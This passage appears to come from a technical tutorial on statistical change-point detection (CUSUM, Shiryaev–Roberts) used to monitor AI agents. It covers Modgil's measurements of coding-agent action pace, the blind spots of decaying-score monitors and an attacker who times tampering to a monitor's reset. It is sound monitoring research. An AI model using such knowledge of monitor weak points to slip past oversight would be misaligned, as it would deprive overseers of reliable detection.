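Modgil also measured real intervals in five debugging runs by an agent built on a small, fast model, gpt-5.4-mini. The median of the 65 intervals was 1.53 seconds and the longest was 15.87 seconds, all within the range where alarms are nearly permanent. The first version of the preprint extended this finding to coding agents in general. The second version withdrew that claim, citing a companion paper in which a production system with larger models acted more slowly. In that system's shorter sessions, the monitor had too little evidence rather than too much.

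A second experiment, with a simpler monitor, shows why the pace of actions matters so much. The monitor adds 0.15 to a running total for each action that produces an error, caps the total at 1, lets it decay with the same half-life and raises an alarm at 0.7. At one action a minute, the total loses about 24% between actions, so even if every action failed, it would level off at 0.62 and never cause an alarm. At 1.53 seconds between actions, the total loses only 0.7% each time, so in a long enough run, an error on about one action in 30 is enough to bring the average level to 0.7.

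Modgil also ran CUSUM on the same sequences of errors. CUSUM subtracts a fixed amount for each observation instead of letting evidence decay with time, so the time between actions does not enter the calculation. Its alarms therefore came at exactly the same steps for all nine intervals in all 20 runs. The sum stays unchanged during a pause without observations, which makes sense when the pause contains no evidence that the agent has recovered.

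A stable result may still be inaccurate. This CUSUM subtracted 0.10 per action, but the runs had error rates from 0.09 to 0.64, so the sum tended to rise in nearly all of them. The recordings also had no known change points for measuring false alarms or delays.

Modgil recommends raising an alarm only when the level crosses 0.7 from below, and not again until it has fallen below 0.5 and risen back above 0.7. This produced between zero and three alarms per run in every condition. The rule prevents a permanent alarm, but it still raises no alarm at a slow pace, because the level never reaches 0.7. It also failed to match human timing in the only run with labels for when someone should intervene, where it matched none of the nine moments on which at least two of three annotators agreed.

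## CUSUM: accumulating evidence and resetting at zero

With a window or an exponentially weighted average, the designer decides in advance how quickly old scores lose their influence. CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, has no fixed memory. It adds up the evidence for a change and starts again from zero whenever the total would become negative:

S(t) = max(0, S(t − 1) + ℓ(t)), with S(0) = 0.

Here ℓ(t) is the log-likelihood ratio of the score at step t. The detector raises an alarm at the first step where S(t) reaches a threshold. Because ℓ(t) is negative on average before a change and positive on average after it, S(t) stays near zero until the change and then climbs.

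### Why the sum resets

Without resets, the running total would tend to fall before a change, which would delay detection. In the Gaussian example, where the mean rises from 0 to 1, each score before the change lowers the total by 0.5 on average. After 500 such steps the total would be around −250, and it would need about 500 steps after the change to climb back to zero. Veeravalli and Banerjee explain that CUSUM instead measures how far the total has risen above its lowest point so far. This gap depends only on evidence since that low point, however long the agent has been running.

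The reset also makes CUSUM equivalent to a search over all possible change points. If the change came at step j, the evidence for it at step t is the sum ℓ(j) + … + ℓ(t). CUSUM's value is the largest of these sums, or zero if all of them are negative.

Recomputing every sum at each step would take more and more work, but Wang and Xie show why storing one number is enough. A new score adds the same amount to the sum for every earlier starting point, so the one with the largest sum stays the same. The only new possibility is that the change has not happened yet, for which the sum is zero. The detector therefore adds the new log-likelihood ratio to the stored number and replaces the result with zero if it is negative. Memory and computing time per step stay constant, which matters for an agent that runs for thousands of steps.

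### The practical form, traced by hand

If normal scores have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the designer wants to detect a rise of δ in the mean, the log-likelihood ratio is δ(x − δ/2). Dividing by δ changes only the scale of the sum and leads to the form that most users know:

S(t) = max(0, S(t − 1) + x(t) − k), with an alarm when S(t) ≥ h.

The *reference value* k is δ/2, halfway between the old mean and the new one. Scores on another scale first need standardising by subtracting their normal mean and dividing by their normal standard deviation.

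In the following trace, k is 0.5 and h is 5. The first three scores are normal, and the change comes at step 4.

| Step | Score | Score − 0.5 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.9 | −1.4 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.4 | −0.1 | 0 |
| 4 (change) | 1.3 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 1.1 |
| 6 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 2.5 |
| 7 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 2.6 |
| 8 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 3.5 |
| 9 | 2.1 | 1.6 | 5.1 (alarm) |

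The alarm comes on the sixth changed score, a detection delay of 5 steps. A single-step rule with a threshold of 3 raises no alarm, because the highest score is 2.1. About one normal score in 56 is higher than that. Together, though, the six changed scores are about 164 times (e^5.1) as probable after a rise of 1 as under normal conditions.

A search over starting points gives the same answer. At step 9, the sums starting at steps 1 to 9 are 3.3, 3.6, 5.0, 5.1, 4.3, 4.0, 2.6, 2.5 and 1.6. The largest is 5.1, for a change at step 4. The sum from step 1 is the total without resets, and at 3.3 it is still below the threshold.

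CUSUM estimates the change point as the step after the last zero. This estimate is correct here, but it can be off by several steps. The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* applies the same rule, also with k = 0.5 and h = 5, to simulated measurements whose mean rises by about 1.3 standard deviations at the eighth observation. The alarm comes at the twelfth, again without any extreme value. But the sum had been above zero since the second observation, so the estimated change point is six steps too early. An investigator relying on it would look for the cause in the wrong part of the record.

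### Calculating the run lengths

How good a detector with k = 0.5 and h = 5 is depends on its average run length (ARL) and on how quickly it reacts. Chen, Yang and Yao (2018), in *A new multivariate CUSUM chart using principal components*, set out an approximation for both that the statistician David Siegmund published in 1985. Let Δ be the mean score minus k, which is the average movement of the sum per step apart from resets, and let b = h + 1.166. For independent normal scores with standard deviation 1, the average number of steps to an alarm is about

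(exp(−2Δb) + 2Δb − 1) / (2Δ²), or b² if Δ = 0.

The sum moves in jumps, which usually carry it past the threshold and would often carry it below zero without the reset. The formula assumes that the sum moves continuously, and the extra 1.166 corrects for these overshoots.

- Under normal conditions, Δ is −0.5 and b is 6.166. The ARL is (e^6.166 − 6.166 − 1)/0.5, or about 938 steps.
- After a rise of 1, Δ is +0.5. The average is (e^−6.166 + 6.166 − 1)/0.5, or about 10.3 steps.

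The second figure assumes that the sum is at zero when the change occurs. It includes the step on which the alarm is raised, so the mean detection delay is one step less. The two results differ so much because Δ changes sign. The exponential term dominates when the sum tends to fall, and an alarm then requires a long run of observations that happen to push the sum up. When the sum tends to rise, that term almost vanishes, and the time to an alarm is roughly the distance to the threshold divided by the average rise per step.

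Published tables agree with these figures. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* gives an ARL of 465.44 steps for a two-sided chart, which runs a second CUSUM to detect falls in the mean. Each side causes half of the false alarms, so the ARL of one side is twice as long, or 931 steps. For a rise of 1 in the mean, the chapter gives an ARL of 10.38 steps.

*Numerical Comparison of CUSUM and Shiryaev-Roberts Procedures for Detecting Changes in Distributions* (Moustakides, Polunchenko and Tartakovsky, 2009) reports that a threshold of about 5.07 gave an ARL of 999 steps and detected the change after an average of 10.25 steps. A higher threshold cannot make detection faster, so the small difference from 10.38 must come from the numerical methods.

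The approximation is less accurate for large changes. Chen and colleagues simulated 10,000 runs for each setting and concluded that the approximation is at most 2% too low, but their results support this only up to a rise of about 1.5. For a rise of 3.5, with the ARL set to 200, the approximation gives 1.50 steps, while the simulations gave about 1.73.

### CUSUM and a single-step rule at equal ARL

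A single-step rule with an ARL of 938 steps has a threshold of about 3.07. After the mean score rises by 1, each score exceeds that threshold with probability 0.019, so the rule takes about 52 steps on average to raise an alarm, compared with about 10 for CUSUM.

Stricter limits on false alarms make the gap much wider. The next table compares the two rules for a rise of 1. It uses Siegmund's approximation for CUSUM with k = 0.5 and sets the single-step threshold to give the same ARL.

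| CUSUM threshold h | ARL | Steps to alarm, CUSUM | Single-step threshold | Steps to alarm, single-step rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 119 | 6.4 | 2.39 | 12 |
| 5 | 938 | 10.3 | 3.07 | 52 |
| 9 | 52,000 | 18 | 4.12 | 1,090 |
| 12 | 1.04 million | 24 | 4.76 | 11,900 |

For the lander, an ARL of 938 steps is too short, because about 41% of fault-free episodes would have a false alarm. Limiting that to 1% requires an ARL of about 50,000 steps. At that ARL, CUSUM could still detect a rise of 1 within about 18 steps, while the single-step rule would need more than two episodes. At an ARL of a million steps, the rule that requires three high scores in a row took about 1,400 steps, far fewer than the single-step rule but almost 60 times as many as CUSUM.

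The comparison looks different for large changes. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* provides the CUSUM figures in the next table, for k = 0.5 and h = 5. The single-step threshold is 3.07.

| Rise in the mean | Steps to alarm, CUSUM | Steps to alarm, single-step rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 38.0 | 197 |
| 1 | 10.4 | 52 |
| 2 | 4.0 | 7.0 |
| 3 | 2.6 | 2.1 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.2 |

After a rise of 4, the single-step rule catches 82% of changes on the first changed score. CUSUM starting from zero catches the change on that score only if it is at least 5.5, which happens 7% of the time, so it usually needs a second score. (Siegmund's approximation gives a delay of 1.7 steps here instead of 2.0.) The difference between the two rules is less than one step, which is unimportant for a slow fault but could matter for an agent whose next action is irreversible.

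This is why, according to the same chapter, people often run both rules at once. Their false alarms add up, so each rule needs a higher threshold. To keep the joint ARL near 938 steps, the designer can give each rule an ARL of about 1,880, with thresholds of 5.7 for CUSUM and 3.27 for the single-step rule. The pair then takes at most about 11.7 steps on average to detect a rise of 1 and at most about 1.3 steps to detect a rise of 4. This is about one step slower than CUSUM alone on small changes and almost as fast as the single-step rule alone on large ones.

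### What the threshold and the starting value do

The threshold h sets how much evidence an alarm requires. With k = 0.5, raising h by 1 multiplies the average time between false alarms (the ARL) by about 2.7 and adds two steps to the time needed to detect a rise of 1. A small increase in delay therefore prevents many false alarms.

The sum can also start above zero. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* describes a head start, which Lucas and Crosier proposed in 1982, in which the sum begins at h/2. With k = 0.5 and h = 5, and a rise of 1 present from the first step, the head start reduces the average detection time from 10.4 to 6.35 steps. The two-sided ARL falls only from 465 to 430 steps. A head start suits an agent that has just restarted after a repair, because the repair may not have worked. If the agent is normal, the sum soon drops to zero and the head start has no further effect.

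### Choosing the reference value, and guessing wrong

The reference value k determines which changes the detector finds fastest. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, traces the choice of setting k to half the target rise to CUSUM's connection with Wald's sequential test. CUSUM works like a series of these tests, each starting at zero and ending in an alarm or a reset. A smaller k detects small changes faster but large ones more slowly.

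The designer of an agent's monitor rarely knows how large the change will be. The next table shows how much a wrong guess delays the alarm. All three detectors have an ARL of about 938 steps, and the entries are the average number of steps to an alarm under Siegmund's approximation.

| Real rise | Designed for 0.5 (k = 0.25, h = 8.5) | Designed for 1 (k = 0.5, h = 5) | Designed for 2 (k = 1, h = 2.6) |
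|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 93 | 142 | 248 |
| 0.5 | 31 | 38 | 77 |
| 1 | 12 | 10 | 14 |
| 2 | 5.3 | 3.9 | 3.3 |

A moderate error in guessing the size of the rise adds little delay. If the real rise is 1, guessing 0.5 adds about two steps and guessing 2 adds about four. Guessing too high adds more delay than guessing too low, and the delay grows quickly with the size of the overestimate. A detector designed for a rise of 2 takes 77 steps to find a rise of 0.5, compared with 31 for one designed for 0.5.

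The reason is the sign of Δ. A change makes the sum climb only if the new mean is higher than k, which is half the rise the designer planned for. After a smaller change the sum still tends to fall, only less steeply than before, and an alarm depends on an unlucky run of high scores, as a false alarm does. Raising the threshold then becomes very costly. Suppose the designer keeps k at 0.5 and doubles h from 5 to 10 to reduce false alarms:

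| Mean score | Steps to alarm with h = 5 | Steps to alarm with h = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (normal) | 938 | 141,000 |
| 0.25 | 142 | 2,070 |
| 0.5 | 38 | 125 |
| 1 | 10 | 20 |

Raising h to 10 doubles the time to detect a rise of 1, which is a reasonable tradeoff for 150 times fewer false alarms. But the time to detect a rise of 0.25 becomes almost 15 times as long, so the detector would nearly always miss such a change in a 500-step episode.

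It is therefore safer to base k on the smallest change worth detecting than on the most likely one. Wang and Xie mention this as one way to choose the distribution after the change. They also describe running several CUSUMs side by side, each designed for a different change. Each CUSUM then needs a higher threshold to keep the joint ARL unchanged, as it does when a single-step rule is added.

### When the sum does not fall under normal conditions

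CUSUM has a long ARL because the sum tends to fall when nothing is wrong. If k equals the normal mean, Δ is zero and the sum has no drift. A random walk without drift typically covers a distance proportional to the square root of the number of steps, so the sum takes about h² steps to travel a distance of h. Siegmund's approximation gives an ARL of (h + 1.166)² steps in this case. Raising h from 5 to 10 then lengthens the ARL from 38 steps to 125, instead of from 938 to 141,000 with the downward drift.

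A slight downward tendency in the sum makes the ARL much longer. *Compute ARLs of CUSUM control charts*, Knoth's documentation for a program that calculates run lengths, lists results for a threshold of 10. The ARL is 125 steps if the sum doesn't fall on average, 400 steps if it falls by an average of 0.125 per step, and 2,072 steps if it falls by an average of 0.25.

Raising the threshold is a poor remedy for zero drift because it slows detection. With k = 0, an ARL of 938 steps requires h = 29.5, and the detector then takes about 30 steps instead of 10 to find a rise of 1. For an ARL of 141,000, it takes about 375 steps instead of 20.

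A designer who underestimates the normal mean can accidentally set k equal to its true value. The next table shows the ARL of both rules when normal scores average more than the designer believed. CUSUM uses k = 0.5 and h = 5, and the single-step rule uses a threshold of 3.07.

| Real mean of normal scores | ARL of CUSUM | ARL of the single-step rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 938 | 938 |
| 0.1 | 415 | 672 |
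| 0.2 | 199 | 487 |
| 0.5 | 38 | 197 |

A small, lasting error in the estimated normal mean affects CUSUM more than the single-step rule because it looks the same as the small, lasting changes that CUSUM is good at detecting. An error in the estimated standard deviation of normal scores affects both rules. If the true value is 1.25 instead of 1, the ARL falls to about 180 steps for CUSUM and 140 for the single-step rule.

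The mean is easy to get wrong for agents, as the late rise in the lander's normal scores and the error rates in Modgil's coding runs showed. Before choosing h, a developer should use fault-free episodes to check that the average score stays clearly below k in every phase of the task.

### Lorden's worst case and Moustakides's theorem

To ask whether any rule is better than CUSUM, one first has to define a single measure of delay, because the average delay depends on when the change comes and on what the scores were before it. Gary Lorden proposed a very cautious measure in 1971. For each possible change point ν, take the history of normal scores that leads to the longest average delay, and then take the change point for which this delay is longest:

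worst-case delay = sup over ν of ess sup E_ν[(T − ν)⁺ | x(1), …, x(ν − 1)].

E_ν is the average when the change comes at step ν, and (T − ν)⁺ is the delay, counted as zero if the alarm comes before the change. The "ess sup" is the largest value over all possible histories of past scores, ignoring those with probability zero. Lorden's problem is to minimise this worst-case delay among all detectors whose ARL is at least a given number γ.

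CUSUM takes longest to detect a change when the earlier observations have left the sum at zero, because a higher sum brings the alarm forward. As Veeravalli and Banerjee point out, the worst-case delay is therefore the delay for a change at the first step, which is easy to simulate. The reset limits this delay by keeping the sum from falling below zero. An exponentially weighted average with no lower limit can be arbitrarily far below zero when the change comes, so its worst-case delay is infinite.

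Lorden proved that CUSUM is asymptotically optimal by this measure, meaning the ratio of its worst-case delay to the smallest possible one approaches 1 as γ grows. Moustakides (1986) proved in *Optimal Stopping Times for Detecting Changes in Distributions* that CUSUM is exactly optimal. For every γ above 1, no detector with an ARL of at least γ has a shorter worst-case delay than a CUSUM whose threshold gives an ARL of exactly γ.

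The single-step rule's advantage for a rise of 4 is consistent with the theorem, which applies to a CUSUM that uses the correct log-likelihood ratio. The CUSUM in that comparison was designed for a rise of 1. A CUSUM designed for a rise of 4, with k = 2 and the same ARL, would be at least as fast as the single-step rule.

Lorden's measure gives the delay for a change that comes at the worst possible moment, which rarely happens. Moustakides and colleagues explain that it suits cases in which whatever causes the change takes the observations into account. An example would be an attacker who can see the monitor's sum and waits until it reaches zero before tampering with an agent. The timing of a fault such as motor wear doesn't depend on the observations, so an average over histories is more natural. In the Gaussian example, the choice of measure makes little difference. At an ARL of about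 1,000 steps, the numerical comparison by Moustakides and colleagues gives a delay of 10.25 steps in the worst case and 9.79 for a change that comes long after monitoring began, with a restart after every false alarm.

The theorem's assumptions are a bigger obstacle. It requires that scores are independent and follow one distribution before the change and another after it, and that the designer knows both distributions. Agents rarely meet any of these conditions, because their scores are correlated, normal behaviour varies with the task, and nobody knows in advance what the next fault will look like. Wang and Xie warn that CUSUM is no longer optimal when the real distributions differ from the assumed ones, and that the loss in performance depends on the size of the mismatch.

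Raising the threshold reduces false alarms less when scores are positively correlated. Suppose that successive normal scores have a correlation of 0.5, which halves with each additional step between scores. With k = 0.5, raising a high threshold by 1 then multiplies the ARL by only about 1.4, compared with 2.7 for independent scores. A threshold from a standard table would cause far more false alarms than the table indicates.

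In 1998 Tze Leung Lai extended CUSUM to dependent observations by using the probability of each observation given all the earlier ones. Veeravalli and Banerjee report that this version is asymptotically optimal as false alarms become rarer. But it requires one model of how each score depends on earlier scores before the change, and another for after it. For an agent, these are even harder to obtain than two fixed distributions.

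CUSUM can still be useful when it is no longer optimal. The practical form needs only scores that average below k in normal operation and above k after the change, not likelihoods. Designers can apply it to a neural network's output as long as they set the threshold from the agent's own fault-free runs rather than from Siegmund's formula.

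## The Shiryaev and Shiryaev–Roberts procedures

CUSUM requires no assumption about when a change is likely to occur. In 1961, Albert Shiryaev instead assumed that the designer knows the probability p that the change occurs at any given step, if it has not occurred already. A detector can then calculate the probability that the change has happened and raise an alarm when that probability is high enough.

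### Updating the probability of a change

Let π(t) be the probability that the change has come by step t, given all the scores so far. Statisticians call it the posterior probability. Each step updates it in two stages. Before the detector sees the new score, the change has had one more opportunity to arrive, so the probability rises to

q(t) = π(t − 1) + (1 − π(t − 1)) × p.

Bayes' rule then takes account of the score through its likelihood ratio L(t):

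π(t) = q(t)L(t) / (q(t)L(t) + 1 − q(t)).

Suppose p is 0.01 and the posterior probability is 20%. The first stage raises it to 20.8%. In the Gaussian example, a score of 2 would then raise it to 54%, while a score of 0 would lower it to 14%.

Shiryaev's procedure raises an alarm at the first step where π(t) reaches a threshold. With a threshold of 1 − α, the false alarm probability P(T < ν) is at most α, because when the alarm sounds, the probability that the change has not yet happened is at most α. For an agent that runs until its first alarm, P(T < ν) is the share of alarms that are false.

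Shiryaev's procedure has the shortest average delay, E[T − ν | T ≥ ν], of all detectors whose false alarm probability is at most α. Polunchenko and Tartakovsky add that the proof requires a threshold that makes this probability exactly α, which is rarely possible. The procedure also minimises a total loss that adds one fixed amount for each false alarm and another for each step of delay.

These results assume independent scores, known distributions and a constant p. Polunchenko, Sokolov and Du (2013) note in *Quickest Change-Point Detection* that the formula for the posterior also holds for dependent observations if each likelihood ratio is conditional on the earlier observations. The simple step-by-step update then works only if that ratio doesn't depend on when the change occurred.

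### What the prior contributes, and what a wrong one costs

The assumed distribution of the change point is called the prior. Its effect is easiest to see in the odds, π(t)/(1 − π(t)):

odds(t) = (odds(t − 1) + p) × L(t)/(1 − p).

For small p, the odds after a given set of scores are almost proportional to p. The nine scores from the CUSUM example give a posterior probability of 85% if p is 0.01, 35% if p is 0.001 and 5% if p is 0.0001. For each tenfold reduction in p, an alarm requires another 2.3 nats of evidence, or between four and five more changed scores.

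This is another form of the problem of rare changes. If one 500-step episode in 1,000 contains a change, p is about two in a million. With the same nine scores, the probability of a change is then only 0.1%.

The prior also raises the odds of a change as time passes, because dividing by 1 − p adds about p to their logarithm at every step, whatever the score. With p = 0.01, this is small compared with the half nat that a changed score adds in the Gaussian example. But if the mean rises by only 0.1, a changed score adds 0.005 nats on average, half as much as the prior.

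In the extreme case, a detector could ignore the scores. If p is 0.01, there is a 99% probability that the change has occurred by step 459, so a detector that always raises its alarm at that step has a false alarm probability of 1%. If p is actually 0.001, the same detector's false alarm probability is 63%.

A detector that uses the scores is less sensitive to a wrong prior, but the prior still matters. Suppose it assumes p = 0.01 and raises an alarm at a posterior probability of 95%. In the Gaussian example, about 3% of its alarms are false if p is really 0.01, and roughly a quarter are false if p is really 0.001. Assuming p = 0.001 when it is really 0.01 reduces false alarms but delays detection by four or five steps.

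Polunchenko and Tartakovsky cite a 2005 result by Tartakovsky and Veeravalli that Shiryaev's procedure is close to optimal for many other priors when the permitted false alarm probability is very low. The result assumes the designer uses the correct prior. A developer might be able to estimate p for a robot joint with a long record of failures, but could hardly do so for a new kind of attack.

### Letting p shrink to zero

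Dividing the odds by p gives a statistic R(t) that follows the rule

R(t) = (1 + R(t − 1)) × L(t)/(1 − p).

As p approaches zero, the prior favours no step over any other, and the rule becomes the Shiryaev–Roberts recursion:

R(t) = (1 + R(t − 1)) × L(t), with R(0) = 0.

The detector raises an alarm when R(t) reaches a threshold A. Shiryaev derived the procedure for a continuous process, and S. W. Roberts studied it in 1966 for a shift in the mean of a Gaussian sequence.

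Multiplying out the recursion shows that R(t) is the sum of the likelihood ratios for a change at each possible point so far. CUSUM keeps only the largest of these ratios. Without the logarithm, its recursion is W(t) = max(1, W(t − 1)) × L(t), so the only difference is that Shiryaev–Roberts adds 1 to the old value, while CUSUM replaces it with 1 if it is lower. The next table traces both procedures on the nine scores, in which the change comes at step 4.

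| Step | Score | Likelihood ratio | CUSUM (largest ratio) | Shiryaev–Roberts (sum of ratios) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| 2 | −0.9 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.43 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.3 |
| 4 (change) | 1.3 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 5.1 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 1.3 | 3.0 | 8.2 |
| 6 | 1.9 | 4.1 | 12 | 37 |
| 7 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 13 | 43 |
| 8 | 1.4 | 2.5 | 33 | 107 |
| 9 | 2.1 | 5.0 | 164 | 535 |

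At step 9, a change at step 4 contributes 164 to the sum and a change at step 3 contributes 148. The other seven starting points together contribute the remaining 223. CUSUM uses only the 164, although the scores barely distinguish a change at step 4 from one at step 3.

The two procedures need different thresholds to have the same ARL. CUSUM with h = 5, a ratio of 148, has an ARL of about 938 steps, and Shiryaev–Roberts needs a threshold of about 526 to match it. With these thresholds, both raise their alarm at step 9.

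### Why the threshold limits false alarms

The Shiryaev–Roberts procedure has a simple guarantee on its ARL. Under normal conditions, a likelihood ratio averages exactly 1. If f is the density of normal scores and g the density after the change, this average is the integral of (g/f) × f = g, which is 1 because g is a density.

Given the past scores, the expected value of R(t) is therefore 1 + R(t − 1). The statistic grows by 1 per step on average, and R(t) − t has an average of zero at every step. Probability theorists call such a process a martingale. Under mild conditions, its average is still zero at a stopping time such as the alarm time T, so

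E∞[R(T)] = E∞[T].

The right-hand side is the ARL. At the alarm R(T) is at least A, so the ARL is at least A too.

The ARL is longer than A because the statistic usually jumps past the threshold. Moustakides and colleagues compared the two procedures numerically and found that an ARL of 1,000 steps requires a threshold of 560 for a rise of 1 in the mean, 748 for a rise of 0.5 and 943 for a rise of 0.1. The jumps are smaller for small changes, so the ARL is then close to A.

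The argument works for any density g, so the guarantee still holds if the designer guesses wrongly what the agent will do after a change, though detection may be slower. The guarantee also covers dependent scores if the designer knows the distribution of each score given the earlier ones before a change.

If the model of normal operation is wrong, the expected value of R(t) before a change can grow exponentially instead of linearly. In the Gaussian example, this happens when normal scores average 0.1 instead of 0, because the likelihood ratio then averages 1.105 instead of 1.

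The guarantee also holds for CUSUM because the largest ratio never exceeds the sum. For h = 5, it guarantees an ARL of only 148 steps, while the actual ARL is about 938. E-detectors, which generalise both statistics, use the same argument.

### Different measures of delay

No detector has the shortest average delay for every possible change point, so the best procedure depends on how one combines these delays. The table covers independent scores with known distributions.

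| Measure of delay | Limit on false alarms | Best procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian average: the mean delay when the change arrives with probability p at each step | P(T < ν) at most α | Shiryaev, exactly |
| Lorden's worst case, over change points and past scores | ARL at least γ | CUSUM, exactly |
| Pollak's worst conditional average: the largest value, over all change points, of E_ν[T − ν \| T ≥ ν] | ARL at least γ | No general solution as of 2011; Shiryaev–Roberts with a suitable starting value comes very close |
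| Stationary average: the mean delay for a change long after monitoring began, with a restart after each false alarm | ARL at least γ | Shiryaev–Roberts, exactly |

The delay measure Moshe Pollak proposed in 1985 averages over the scores before the change, whereas Lorden's assumes the least favourable ones. Polunchenko and Tartakovsky prefer Pollak's for practical purposes because they consider Lorden's overly pessimistic. The two measures are equal for CUSUM and for Shiryaev–Roberts started at zero, because both procedures are slowest when the change comes at the first step.

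The stationary average follows from Shiryaev's problem as p shrinks. For very small p, the change comes before the alarm with a probability of about p × ARL. The expected delay, counted as zero after a false alarm, is about p times the sum of the expected delays for all change points. Dividing one by the other cancels p:

stationary average delay = Σ E_ν[(T − ν)⁺] / E∞[T], summed over all change points ν.

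Polunchenko and Tartakovsky credit a 2009 paper by Pollak and Tartakovsky with the proof that Shiryaev–Roberts minimises this average. This average suits an agent that runs for a long time and restarts its monitor after each false alarm. Pollak's measure is more relevant for an agent that may have been faulty from its first step.

### Starting above zero

Shiryaev–Roberts is slow to detect early changes because its statistic starts at zero and takes time to reach its usual range. Pollak proposed drawing the starting value at random from the distribution that the statistic settles into after a long time without an alarm, which makes the average delay the same for every change point. This variant is known as Shiryaev–Roberts–Pollak. As the ARL grows, the gap between its worst conditional delay and the smallest that any procedure with the same ARL can achieve shrinks to zero.

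The distribution of the random starting value is hard to calculate, and Polunchenko and Tartakovsky report that the variant had not been used in practice. A simpler variant, Shiryaev–Roberts–r, starts at a fixed value r. In Bayesian terms, this assumes that the probability that the agent changed before monitoring began is r times the probability that it changes at any one step. A high r therefore serves the same purpose as CUSUM's head start.

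Starting at r shortens the ARL by about r steps if the threshold stays the same, so the designer has to raise the threshold to keep the same ARL. Moustakides and colleagues calculated the effect for a small rise of 0.1 in the mean and an ARL of 1,000 steps. Delays in this and the following tables are T − ν + 1, following the convention in these papers.

| Starting value | Threshold | Change at the first step | After 100 normal steps | After 400 | After 1,000 |
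|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 944 | 298.5 | 230.2 | 182.9 | 181.4 |
| 211 | 1,142 | 202.8 | 196.4 | 202.5 | 202.8 |
| 333 | 1,258 | 174.9 | 191.6 | 213.1 | 214.3 |
| Random | 1,174 | 206.1 | 206.1 | 206.1 | 206.1 |

Starting at 211 instead of zero reduces the worst average delay by almost a third but adds about 21 steps to the delay on late changes. It is also slightly faster than the random start at every change point. Of the four starts, 333 is the fastest to detect a change at the first step and the slowest to detect late changes.

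Polunchenko and Tartakovsky describe two special models in which a fixed start is exactly optimal by Pollak's measure and the random start is not, but their proof covers only ARLs below about 2.2 steps. For useful ARLs, numerical results show that the best fixed start has a delay so close to a lower bound that a better detector could reduce it very little.

### How large the differences are

*Nearly Optimal Change-Point Detection with an Application to Cybersecurity* (2012) compares all four procedures on two changes in Gaussian observations. The first is a rise of about 0.32 standard deviations, with an ARL of 10,000 steps. The second is a rise of about 0.03 standard deviations, with an ARL of 1,000. "Late" refers to changes that occur once the average delay no longer depends on the change point.

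| Procedure | Rise of 0.32, immediate | Rise of 0.32, late | Rise of 0.03, immediate | Rise of 0.03, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUSUM | 105.0 | 95.5 | 563 | 463 |
| Shiryaev–Roberts | 112.9 | 94.0 | 722 | 263 |
| Shiryaev–Roberts–Pollak | 94.1 | 94.1 | 503 | 503 |
| Shiryaev–Roberts–r | 93.4 | 94.0 | 495 | 494 |

For the larger change, the choice between CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts hardly matters. CUSUM is eight steps faster on an immediate change and about 1.5 steps slower on a late one. The two are equally fast when the change comes after 60 normal steps.

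The large differences for the smaller change are less useful than they look. Each changed observation provides about 0.0005 nats, so 1,000 of them provide only half a nat, which is too little for reliable detection. According to the paper, the Shiryaev–Roberts statistic for such a small change is almost a straight line that rises by 1 per step. The detector therefore behaves much like a timer set to about 1,000 steps. After 1,000 steps without an alarm, one is due soon even if nothing has changed, which helps to explain the short delay for late changes.

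A timer that raises an alarm every 1,000 steps, regardless of the scores, has an ARL of 1,000 and a stationary average delay of about 500 steps. For the smaller change, the stationary average delay is 396 steps for Shiryaev–Roberts, 472 for CUSUM, 478 for the variant with a fixed start and 503 for the one with a random start. Only Shiryaev–Roberts improves on the timer by more than 6%.

The numerical comparison by Moustakides and colleagues shows how the differences depend on the size of the change. These are their results for an ARL of 1,000 steps:

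| Rise in the mean | Stationary delay, CUSUM | Stationary delay, Shiryaev–Roberts | Worst delay, CUSUM | Worst delay, Shiryaev–Roberts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 683 | 485 | 819 | 955 |
| 0.1 | 206 | 194 | 243 | 299 |
| 0.5 | 28.0 | 27.4 | 30.6 | 34.1 |
| 1 | 9.8 | 9.6 | 10.3 | 11.1 |

For a rise of 0.01, CUSUM's stationary delay is longer than the timer's. For a rise of 0.5 or more, Shiryaev–Roberts detects late changes less than one step sooner than CUSUM, and its worst-case delay is one to four steps longer. Errors in the assumed normal mean or change size affect delay far more than these differences do. A developer can reasonably choose between the two procedures on other grounds, such as the guaranteed ARL of Shiryaev–Roberts or how easily CUSUM estimates the change point.

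The 2012 paper also tests Shiryaev–Roberts and CUSUM on a recording of a real attack, in which 143 machines flooded a network with traffic. Average traffic rose from about 13,330 packets per second to 17,724, an increase of more than eight standard deviations that any reasonable detector would notice at once. To make detection harder, the paper rescales the attack traffic to an average of 13,600, an increase of about half a standard deviation. With thresholds set for an ARL of 1,000 samples, Shiryaev–Roberts detected the weakened attack after about 30 samples, or 15 seconds, and CUSUM after about 36.

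*Nearly Optimal Change-Point Detection with an Application to Cybersecurity* attributes this lead to the optimality of Shiryaev–Roberts for late changes and predicts a much larger advantage on a longer recording. But the calculations for a rise of 0.5 give an average advantage of only 0.6 steps, which suggests otherwise. The six-sample difference on one recording could easily be due to chance.

In this test, each detector raised three false alarms during the roughly 200 normal samples before the attack. If the ARL were 1,000 and the samples were independent, the probability of three or more would be only about 0.1%. The normal traffic fitted a Gaussian distribution well, so the likely reason is that successive samples were correlated. The extra false alarms did far more harm than choosing the slower procedure would have.

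### Tracking the time since the last change

Machine learning researchers often use Bayesian online change-point detection, which Ryan Adams and David MacKay described in 2007. Shiryaev's procedure calculates the probability that a single change has happened, while Adams and MacKay's method keeps a probability for every possible number of steps since the last change. Researchers call this number the run length, but it is unrelated to the average run length to a false alarm.

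At each step, every candidate run length either grows by one or, with a small assumed probability, returns to zero because a new change has occurred. The next score raises the probability of the candidates that predicted it well. Each candidate bases its prediction only on the scores since its own change point. The designer therefore has to choose a family of distributions, but doesn't need to know the exact distribution before or after a change. The method also handles repeated changes. The basic version adds a candidate at every step, so a long sequence of scores requires discarding the improbable ones.

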